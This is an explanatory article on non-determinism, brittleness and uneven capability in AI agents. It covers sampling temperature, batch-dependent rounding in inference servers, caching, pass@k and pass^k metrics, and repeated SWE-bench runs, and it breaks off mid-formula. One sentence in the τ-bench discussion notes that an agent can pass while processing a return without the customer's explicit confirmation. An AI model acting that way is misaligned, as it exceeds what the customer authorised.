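# Why AI agents are hard to characterise: varying runs, sensitivity to small changes, and uneven capabilities

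## What it means to characterise an AI agent's behaviour

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, letting it use tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and see the results. Companies use agents to repair software, handle refunds and do research on the web. Characterising an agent means describing what it will do and what it can do, accurately enough that the description holds for requests nobody has tried yet. Anyone deciding whether to release an agent, or how much to entrust to it, relies on such a description.

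Three properties make an AI agent's behaviour hard to characterise. An agent can take a different path each time it starts from the same point (non-determinism). Its results can change when someone rewords a request without changing the meaning (brittleness). It can also succeed at tasks that people find hard while failing tasks that people find easy (jaggedness). An agent produces its behaviour one small piece of text at a time, which helps explain where these properties come from.

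### From tokens to actions

A language model works with tokens, units of text that may be a whole word or part of one. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability of coming next is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

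where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of the next token is.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, works through this formula for a customer-support agent handling a refund dispute. In a simplified version of the example, only three tokens can come next: "lookup" (check the order), "escalate" (pass the case to a human) and "clarify" (ask the customer a question), with scores of 2, 1 and 0 respectively.

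| Temperature | lookup | escalate | clarify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The rows use the same scores and differ only in temperature. The software then draws one token at random with these probabilities. At temperature 1, the agent checks the order about two times in three and escalates about one time in four. At temperature zero, the formula would divide by zero, so software instead takes the most probable token every time, though outputs can still vary.

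Language models choose tokens at random partly because searching for the most probable text can give poor results. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that this search made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, get stuck in repetitive loops, while sampling from the full range of tokens made its text incoherent. Models have improved enormously since, but Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* still recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns of looping and worse performance below that. With some newer models, testers cannot reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores the setting, and Schmalbach, in *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature...*, reports the same of two Google models.

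Once the software has drawn a token, it adds the token to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again. This repeats until the response is complete. The scaffold, which is the program that supplies the model with instructions, tools and memory, runs a larger loop around this one. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the larger loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold combines its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request into a text and sends it to the model. The model produces either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model produces a tool call, the scaffold executes it, appends the output to everything that came before and sends the longer text back. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user, which may happen only after hundreds of tool calls.

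Each new input therefore contains the old one, at least until the text grows so long that the scaffold replaces it with a summary. A token drawn early influences everything after it. In the refund dispute, "lookup" adds an order record to the model's input, and the model may then issue a refund. After "escalate", the record never enters the input and the customer waits for a human. Many draws make no difference because they only decide between two ways of phrasing the same thing, but a draw that decides between two tools can change the rest of the run.

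### Behaviour as a distribution

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including the model's text, the tool calls and the tools' outputs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 1.88 million tool calls over 60,000 runs of agents that repair software, or about 31 per run. If an agent makes 30 decisions in a run, and each has three acceptable options, there are 3³⁰ acceptable trajectories, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, which is far too many to read.

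The number is illustrative, since in real tasks many of these paths would merge again and some decisions have only one sensible option. But the same arithmetic shows why we may learn little about an agent's behaviour from a "typical" run. If all 30 decisions had the probabilities in the table's row for temperature 1, the most probable trajectory would occur in about one run in 200,000. At temperature 0.5, it would occur in 1.4% of runs.

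Agents can take different paths to the same result. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes agents that start from the same point and take entirely different valid routes, one searching three sources and another ten. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test for customer-service agents, allows for this by scoring mainly the end state. A run succeeds if the shop's or airline's database ends up exactly as it should and the customer has received the necessary information. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can therefore break the rules and still pass, for example by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

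An agent can follow different trajectories on the same task, so characterising its behaviour means describing a probability distribution over trajectories. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, write this distribution as π(*y* | *x*), the probability of the trajectory *y* given the task and its context *x*. At each step of the loop, the model's response has a probability given all the text so far, and the tool's reply has a probability given the action and the state of the world at that moment. Multiplying these probabilities over all steps gives the probability of the trajectory.

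The distribution therefore depends on the model, the scaffold, the input and the environment. For this reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes evaluating an agent as evaluating the model and the scaffold together. The environment also affects results. Anthropic found that scores on a software-repair test were 1.54 percentage points higher with five times the memory. Its engineers also had the impression that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because response times depend on traffic, but they did not measure this formally.

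A test run is one sample from this distribution. Whoever runs an agent ten times on a task has seen ten draws.

### Separating the three obstacles

What a tester varies determines which of the three properties shows up.

Non-determinism is the spread within a single distribution, where outputs differ even though the tester varies nothing. Some of this spread comes from random draws, which Hydari and Iqbal point out can be replayed if the tester controls the machine and fixes the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random sequence. Fixing the seed does not prevent other differences between runs, such as a web page changing or a database timing out.

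An agent is brittle if the distribution of its behaviour changes a lot when the tester varies a detail that should not matter, such as the phrasing of a request or the name of a tool. To test for jaggedness, the tester varies the task itself and compares the agent's pattern of strengths and weaknesses with people's.

Run-to-run variation, brittleness and jaggedness are easy to confuse. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time on each of two wordings of a request, and a tester runs each wording once, the agent will succeed on one and fail on the other in 48% of such pairs (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The tester could mistake this for brittleness, and only repeated runs of each wording can show whether the wording matters. Similarly, a failure on an easy task may come from an unlucky phrasing and be weak evidence of how well the agent handles the task. Before measuring brittleness or jaggedness, someone also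 has to decide which details should not matter, and which tasks count as easy and for whom.

Conventional software is usually easier to characterise. Testers give a function an input and compare the output with the one they expect, and a test that passes once will pass again on the same code. They can also read the code to see which other inputs a result applies to. If one rule covers every refund under $100, a test at $50 is good evidence about $51. There are exceptions, such as programs whose results depend on the timing of events, but engineers treat that as a defect and try to remove it. With an agent, a passed test only raises the estimated probability of success, and no written rule shows whether the result applies to similar requests.

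The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that measurements support a claim only about the exact configuration that will go into use, and that a change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow calls for new tests of whatever it affects. They draw on reliability engineering, which estimates how often machines fail under stated conditions, and think its methods apply to AI systems if engineers reinterpret the terms. "Stress" can mean altered queries, "repair" can mean retraining the model, and engineers can measure exposure in tool calls, as they would in miles for a car.

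### Three measures of success

Most published results give success rates and leave the trajectories aside. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes average pass rates as the British institute's usual way of reporting, and warns that they can flatten important differences when used alone. The average pass rate is also known as pass@1: the probability that a single run succeeds, averaged over tasks. Two related measures look at several runs of the same task:

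- pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, averaged over tasks.
- pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the probability that all *k* runs succeed, averaged over tasks.

If each run on a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the probability that all *k* succeed is *p*ᵏ. Each probability is then averaged over tasks.

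The order matters, as two hypothetical agents illustrate. Agent A solves each of ten tasks with probability 0.6, while agent B always solves the same six and never solves the other four.

| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 93.6% | 21.6% | 99.99% | 0.6% |
| Agent B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The two agents have the same pass@1 but behave very differently in use. Agent A will get nearly any task right if someone can check its work and let it try again, but it is unsuitable for a job that has to go right every time. Retrying does not help agent B, but a user who knows which six tasks it can do may rely on it completely for those. Putting the 60% average into the formula for pass^3 gives 21.6% for both agents, which is far too low for B. Milletarì and Kundu warn against this shortcut, which underestimates pass^k and overestimates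 pass@k whenever success rates differ between tasks.

The right measure depends on the job. Researchers on code generation adopted pass@k because they had automatic tests that could pick out a working program from several attempts. Without such a check, one success in ten runs is much less useful, because nobody knows which run succeeded. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for customer service, where each customer gets only one run and expects it to work.

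Testers have to estimate *p*. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs on a task, the standard estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. With six successes in ten runs, 20 of the 120 groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate is 16.7%. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.6 would give 21.6%, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this method gives estimates that are too high on average. Both methods assume that the runs do not affect one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds when earlier runs leave the outside world unchanged. In τ-bench's simulated shop, a customer can cancel a pending order only once, so without a reset the second run would face a different task.

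One run per task cannot reliably separate agent A from agent B, because both solve six tasks on average. A second run of all ten tasks nearly always separates them, because agent B repeats its pattern of successes and failures exactly, while agent A does so about once in 700 attempts. Confirming that agent B never solves certain tasks is much harder, because ten failures in ten runs of a task are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate of up to 26%.

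More runs also do not make up for too few tasks. Suppose the ten tasks are a random sample from a much larger set, and a tester wants the agent's average success rate on that larger set. In Milletarì and Kundu's analysis, the variance of the estimate from *M* tasks with *N* runs each is

τ² / *M* + *q* / (*N* × *M*)

where τ² is the variance of the success probabilities between tasks, and *q* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a single run's result. If all tasks are like agent A's, τ² is zero and *q* is 0.24. A hundred runs per task then shrink the standard error from 15.5 percentage points to 1.5. For an agent like B it is the other way round: *q* is zero and τ² is 0.24, and after a hundred runs per task the standard error is still 15.5 points. Only more tasks would bring it down, and they would have to resemble the tasks that the agent will meet in use.

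## One prompt sent a thousand times with the temperature at zero

Identical requests often produce different answers at temperature zero, even though no random draw remains. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains most of this variation and shows how to remove it.

The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct. Those eight answers account for at most eight of the 80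 versions, so the other 992 must have later split into at least 72. After the lab changed the way the server adds numbers, all 1,000 answers were identical.

### From a rounding error to a different word

Computers usually store numbers in a floating-point format, which works like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. If there is room for three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250 instead of 1253.4. Because the computer rounds after each addition, the order of the additions can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme example:

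(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the top line, 0.1 disappears because it is too small to register next to 10²⁰. In the bottom line, the two huge numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1. The lab also added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, all extremely close to zero.

A language model computes its scores from a very large number of such sums, and the order of addition within them depends on how busy the server is. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, because a graphics processor (GPU) works much more efficiently on many requests at once. Small programs called kernels then carry out each mathematical operation on the GPU's many cores. If the batch is large, a kernel can give each core whole sums to work out. If the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so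 the kernel may split each sum into parts, spread the parts over several cores and add up the partial results. The order of additions for a user's request can therefore change with the number of other people using the server at that moment.

The effect on the scores is tiny, and it changes the chosen token only when the top two are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's preferred next token when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The preferred token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. At all 62, the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart, so the leading token was at most about 5% more probable than its rival (51% against 49%, for example). If each token independently had a 0.19% chance of changing, 61% of 500-token answers would contain at least one change.

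One changed token is enough to alter the rest of an answer, because it becomes part of the input for everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then sent them again under normal traffic with changing batches. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs hardly matched again. The texts do diverge, though the paper's position-by-position comparison somewhat exaggerates how much, since a single extra word shifts all the words that follow.

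### Why parallel threads are not to blame

Thinking Machines Lab points out that a language model normally computes its scores without using GPU operations whose results depend on the order in which parallel threads finish. People often blame the threads for the varying outputs, on the theory that they finish in an unpredictable order and their results are added up as they arrive. The lab agrees that some GPU operations work this way, but when it multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, it got the same result each time, down to the last bit.

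A server that receives the same requests, grouped in the same way, will therefore return the same answers. But each user controls only one of those requests, and the rest of the traffic varies unpredictably, so a server that is deterministic to its operator can give a user different answers to the same prompt. This can also happen on processors other than GPUs.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) supports this explanation. Its tests gave identical results when the hardware, software, number format and division of the model between GPUs were all the same. An exception came from particular kernels for unpacking compressed models.

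Thinking Machines Lab's remedy, batch-invariant computation, makes every kernel add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. Three operations need new kernels: normalisation (which rescales numbers), matrix multiplication and attention (which combines information from different tokens). Attention is the hardest. Suppose a kernel has to add up contributions from 1,000 earlier tokens. An ordinary kernel might split them into four parts of 250 to occupy four cores, and into a different number of parts at another time. The batch-invariant kernel always splits them into parts of 256, with a remainder of 232, so the boundaries and the order of addition stay the same.

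This slows the server down, because the fixed order is not always the fastest one. The lab measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. With the batch-invariant kernels it took 55 seconds, and 42 after an improvement to the attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. Gond and colleagues found that when only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the server's output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.

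Newer methods have less overhead. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text normally, recompute it in groups of a fixed size, and go back to the last matching token if the results differ. More than half of requests need no such correction. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the ordinary kernels and pads the batches to control the sizes the kernels receive, which gives 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant computation. *Detent* (2026) holds constant the information the server uses to choose between kernels, and reports nearly normal speed. The Chinese company DeepSeek has built batch-invariant kernels into a major model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal. Overhead is now a weaker objection than it was in 2025, although vLLM, another widely used serving program, still labels the feature as beta in its *Batch Invariance* documentation.

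### Agents and the server's memory

Like batching, caching can change the order of addition. An agent's scaffold sends the whole growing text back to the model at every step, so servers save time by caching, or storing, their intermediate results for the part they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured how this affects agents, using small open models on 80 tasks that required using tools over several turns. The temperature was zero, and the server handled one request at a time, so batching could not affect the results.

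With the cache off, repeated runs produced identical tokens in all ten configurations. Turning the cache on changed the agent's trajectory on 36% to 91% of the tasks, depending on the configuration. The likely reason is again the order of addition, since the model processes fewer tokens at once when it reuses cached results, but the study did not inspect the kernels directly. The first difference usually came early in the run. In an agent, such a difference may change a tool call and therefore everything the agent sees next, which is one reason agents can vary at temperature zero.

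Repeated runs with the cache on also differed, mostly because the server still held material from earlier work, which was not part of the user's prompt and which the user could not see. In llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own machine, two runs with the default settings differed on 31 of the 80 tasks. They differed on only one after the experimenters switched off a second cache, which stores whole conversations. When they restored the cache to the same state before each attempt, the server repeated its answers exactly.

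The text can change without the results getting worse overall. On school mathematics problems, the cache changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. It may still make the particular answer a user cares about wrong.

### How much test scores can move

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how hardware and batch size affect test scores. They ran four models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, GPU counts of two or four, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated this in several number formats. BF16, a common choice because it saves memory and time, stores each number in 16 bits, seven of which hold its digits. FP32 uses 32 bits, 23 of them for the digits, so its rounding errors are far smaller.

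The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy over the 12 configurations, in percentage points. AIME'24 contains problems from a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, and MATH500 is a larger set of mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
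| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer and so have more opportunities to diverge. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the most likely next tokens were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In another configuration, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

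The standard deviation of 9.15 points corresponds to fewer than three questions, because AIME'24 has only 30 questions, each worth 3.33 points. For comparison, the share of heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin has a standard deviation of 9.1 points. The estimate is also rough because it comes from only 12 configurations. On MATH500, the same model's score varied by only about one point, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged at some stage in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Most of the differences in wording evidently either did not affect whether the answer was right or cancelled out.

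Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who compares two models by running each once on a short test. A lead of five points on AIME'24 could come from the choice of GPU. Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs with random sampling, and FP32 for testers who can do only one run at temperature zero. When they sampled answers from the first model in the table at temperature 0.7, the spread between configurations in BF16 fell from 1.72 points with 16 runs per question to 0.37 points with 64.

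Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of addition, so the same setup gives exactly the same result every time, but a different type of GPU or a new software version may give another. FP32 doesn't fix the order, but it makes the errors so small that they rarely matter, even when the hardware changes. It doesn't guarantee identical results, and it roughly doubles the memory and time the model needs. Yuan and colleagues reduce the memory use with LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverge.

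### Training a model to avoid near-ties

All these methods change how a server runs a finished model. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried changing the model itself, so that fewer of its decisions would be close enough for a rounding error to reverse. They fine-tuned models, which means training them further on a limited set of examples, and added a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = max(0, *m* − *g*)

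Here *g* is the gap between the two highest scores and *m* is the target gap. The penalty is zero if *g* is at least *m*. They set *m* to twice the 99.9th percentile of the rounding effect's size, since rounding could lower the highest score by that percentile value and raise the second-highest by the same amount.

On school mathematics problems, the number of changed tokens fell from 197 with ordinary fine-tuning to 128, a 35% drop. The share of answers that differed between a batch of one and a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy also fell from 35.9%, by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points depending on the size of *m*. The penalty favours decisive predictions whether or not they are right, so some loss of accuracy is not surprising.

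The remaining changes happened at gaps as wide as before, because the training doesn't affect the hardware's rounding errors. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty write that the method "does not, and cannot, deliver determinism". They trained only models with up to about half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and found little or no benefit on material unlike the training examples. Fixing the arithmetic looks like a much more promising way to make servers repeatable.

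In their measurements, batching had no effect on one model for texts of exactly 512 tokens, because the kernels added numbers in the same order at every batch size tested. At 384 tokens, about half of the gaps between scores shifted with batches of 8 or 16, so someone who tested only the longer texts would have wrongly concluded that batching had no effect.

### Whether answers should be repeatable

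Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object to the goal itself in *Stochastic CHAOS*. They argue that a language model is a probability distribution over answers, and that forcing it to give one answer per prompt hides its uncertainty, the other lines of reasoning it might follow and the dangerous answers it occasionally gives. They think developers should care less about getting identical text each time than about whether the possible answers keep the same frequencies from one set of runs to the next, and whether the meaning stays the same when the wording varies.

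One study tested 17 models on four standard language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and on altered versions of the same examples. It compared a single answer at temperature zero with a majority vote among ten answers at a temperature of 0.7. For each method, it divided the accuracy on the altered examples by the accuracy on the originals. For Claude, Anthropic's model, this ratio was between 0.79 and 0.82 with single answers and between 0.85 and 0.91 with votes. Voting did better for nearly every model and task.

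I would expect that result even if repeatability did no harm, because the experiment compares one answer with ten.

A majority vote tends to beat a single answer when the right answer is the most common one. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, and a majority vote among nine of its answers is right 73% of the time. The experiment is good evidence for asking more than once, but it does not test whether a server should add numbers in a fixed order.

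Determinism does not require a temperature of zero. In SGLang's deterministic mode, the random numbers come from a seed, and LMSYS reports that the same input and seed always give the same answer, even at higher temperatures. Ten seeds can produce ten different answers, and anyone with the same setup can reproduce all ten, along with the result of any vote among them. Thinking Machines Lab wants repeatable arithmetic partly for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own randomly sampled answers. In one of its experiments, training collapsed because the software that generated the answers and the software that trained the model computed slightly different probabilities. Training went smoothly when the probabilities matched exactly, though a standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

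Joshi and colleagues are right about the narrower point that a repeatable answer is a single sample. If a tester sends the request from the refund example 1,000 times to a deterministic server at temperature zero, the agent will check the order 1,000 times. The tester learns no more than from the first request, and can't tell that the agent would send about a quarter of customers to a human if the company ran it at temperature 1.

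Leaving the rounding errors in place would not help this tester. The scores for checking and escalating are 2 and 1, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report changes only at smaller gaps, so an ordinary server would very probably give the same 1,000 results. Accidental variation affects near-ties and doesn't reveal the other likely answers, which makes it a poor substitute for deliberate sampling. A tester who wants to know how often the agent escalates should raise the temperature to the one customers will get and use many seeds.

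Deterministic computation helps engineers find out why something happened. If an engineer changes one line of a program and the output changes, the new line must have caused it. On an ordinary server, the traffic could have caused it instead. Joshi and colleagues accept this use, and LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. An engineer can also replay an agent's failed run step by step, provided that the tools return the same outputs as before. Hydari and Iqbal suggest recording those outputs and freezing the documents and memory that went into the model's input, because a live database may return something else the next day.

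A deterministic server does not make an agent robust to rewording. Changing one word of a request creates a different input, which produces different scores, so the server may answer the original correctly every time and the reworded version wrongly every time.

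## Sixty thousand attempts at repairing software

Developers usually compare coding agents by the share of tasks each one solves on a standard test, and they often give the agent only one try at each task. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much this score changes when the same agent repeats the test. They used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems reported in open-source software projects. The agent edits the project's code, and automated tests then check whether the problem is fixed.

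The study combined three models from 2025 with two scaffolds. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model from Alibaba, and DeepSWE-preview is the same model after further training on software repair. Devstral-2, from the French company Mistral, is about four times as large as either. The researchers wrote one scaffold, nano-agent, themselves, so that none of the models could have been trained with it. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers had used it to train their model.

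Each of the six agents ran at two temperatures, zero and the one its model's developers recommend. In each of these 12 configurations, the agent attempted all 500 tasks once per round for ten rounds, making 60,000 runs in total. The table gives the average share of tasks solved per round and the standard deviation across the ten rounds.

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
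| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 23.9% ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4% ± 1.2 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 34.9% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8% ± 1.6 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten rounds were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two rounds by an unchanged agent differ by two points or more about a third of the time. A developer who changed the agent between two rounds could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement.

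Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviation stayed the same or rose in all six comparisons, though ten rounds give only a rough estimate of it. Some variation is expected even at temperature zero because of the rounding effects in busy servers. DeepSWE-preview's score in nano-agent also fell with the change, from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Some differences in the table are far too large to be luck. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, and one round of each would have been enough to reveal a clear gap. Gains of two or three points, which papers and product announcements often report, are hard to tell from luck.

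### Where two runs part

Two runs at the same task usually diverge almost immediately. At temperature 1.0, the median first difference between runs of DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent was at the fifth token after the shared instructions. At temperature zero, it was at the 56th. Both are within the first 1% of the trajectory.

One task concerns Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The agent has to add a method to Django's Paginator class, which splits a long list into pages, so that a program can loop over those pages directly. Qwen3-32B attempted this twice in nano-agent at temperature zero. Its reasoning was identical in both runs for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

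The first tool calls then also differed. In the run that began with "search", the agent assumed it knew where the class was and searched a single file. It found the class but inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax, and the run failed. In the run that began with "check", the agent searched a whole directory, went through the code more carefully, found the right place and solved the task.

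As in the refund dispute, a different tool call put different text into the model's input. Edits can have a larger effect because they change the files the agent works on for the rest of the run.

But the Django example doesn't show that the wording at token 94 decided the outcome. Both runs found the class, and the failed run went wrong later, when the agent chose where to put the method. Many other tokens came between the first search and that edit, and some of them could also have been different. To find out how much the first search mattered, someone would have to restart the agent many times after each of the two searches and compare the success rates.

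Other evidence suggests that an early split between runs does not predict failure well by itself. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 100 tasks and checked whether agreement between the runs at the second step predicted a correct final result. Second-step agreement scored between 0.49 and 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Agreement between the final answers was a better predictor, scoring between 0.62 and 0.78.

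Runs can also differ because the task is ambiguous. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that 60% of first differences between runs came within the first two tool-calling steps, and that ambiguous tasks reduced consistency more than the choice between six models did. If a request has two reasonable readings, a clearer request would remove some of the variation.

### Different paths and different results

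Variation between trajectories matters much less if all of them end in a working program. *SkillFlow* (2026) describes four runs of a single SWE-bench task, two of which succeeded. In one, the agent searched the code, made two edits and checked the result. In the other, its first edit produced an error, so it looked at the file again and corrected the edit. In the two failed runs, the agent kept searching and viewing files without making a successful edit. The text of all four trajectories differed, but the difference that mattered was whether the agent successfully edited the code.

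Error messages are one reason why runs that diverge can still reach the same repair. An agent that takes a wrong turn may learn of it from a failed test and end up with the same repair as an agent that never took it. A pass/fail score then treats both runs as equal. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against taking steady scores as proof that an agent behaves the same way each time, since many different trajectories lead to the same test result.

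Some differences between agents are also stable. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) analysed 143,209 trajectories and found that agents with nearly equal success rates can work in reproducibly different ways. They may therefore differ in habits that matter to a user, such as how much they read before they edit.

The variation between runs depends on what success requires. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve scientific machine-learning models, with four runs on each of six problems. Gains from ordinary engineering, such as switching to a stronger underlying model, appeared in every run. One problem required a non-obvious reformulation of the training objective, which the agent found in only two of four runs. A single run would not have shown this inconsistency.

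### What the average hides

With ten runs per task, Bjarnason and colleagues could estimate how often an agent would succeed at least once, or every time, in several attempts. If the agent solves task *i* in *c*ᵢ of *m* runs, the estimates over *N* tasks are

pass@k = (1 / *N*) × Σᵢ [1 − C(*m* − *c*ᵢ, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)]

pass^k = (1 / *N*) × Σᵢ C(*c*ᵢ, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. Ten runs contain 252 different groups of five. If the agent solved a task in three of the ten runs, 21 of these groups contain only failures. The task then counts as 91.7% towards pass@5 and as zero towards pass^5, because no group contains five successes.

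DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4% at its recommended temperature. The next table compares its results over five runs with the results expected if it had a 34.4% chance of solving each task.

| | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| If all tasks were equally hard | 87.9% | 0.5% |

The measured figures differ so much from the predicted ones that the tasks must vary greatly in difficulty for this agent. In an average group of five runs, it solved 15.5% of the tasks every time, never solved 47.1%, and solved the other 37.4% in only some runs.

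A simple model reproduces these results surprisingly well. It assumes that the agent always solves 72 of the 500 tasks, never solves 228, and has a 50% chance on each of the other 200. Its pass@1 would then be 34.4%, its pass@5 about 53% and its pass^5 about 16%. The real success rates are surely spread more widely, and other mixtures would fit too, but the model helps explain how an agent's average can be steady while its results on single tasks are very uncertain.

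In this model, about 100 tasks change their result from one round to the next. About half go from failure to success and half from success to failure, so the changes nearly cancel out in the total, but this doesn't help a user with one particular problem. The number of solved tasks has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about seven, which is 1.4 percentage points on a test of 500, compared with a measured value of 1.5.

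*AgentLens* (2026) observed the same thing directly by running the same test on the model GLM-5.1 five times. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100, but of the 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

Stronger agents also vary between runs. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, so on average 27% of tasks had both successes and failures across five runs. Retries helped the same model most in R2E-Gym at temperature zero, where five attempts raised the share of solved tasks from 35.4% to 60.3%. That is still less than the 63.8% it solved in a single attempt in nano-agent, so changing the scaffold helped more than four extra attempts did.

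### How many runs a comparison needs

To compare two agents fairly, a tester has to run enough rounds for the random differences to average out. Bjarnason and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of rounds that each agent needs:

*n* ≥ 2 × (2.80 × *σ* / Δ)²

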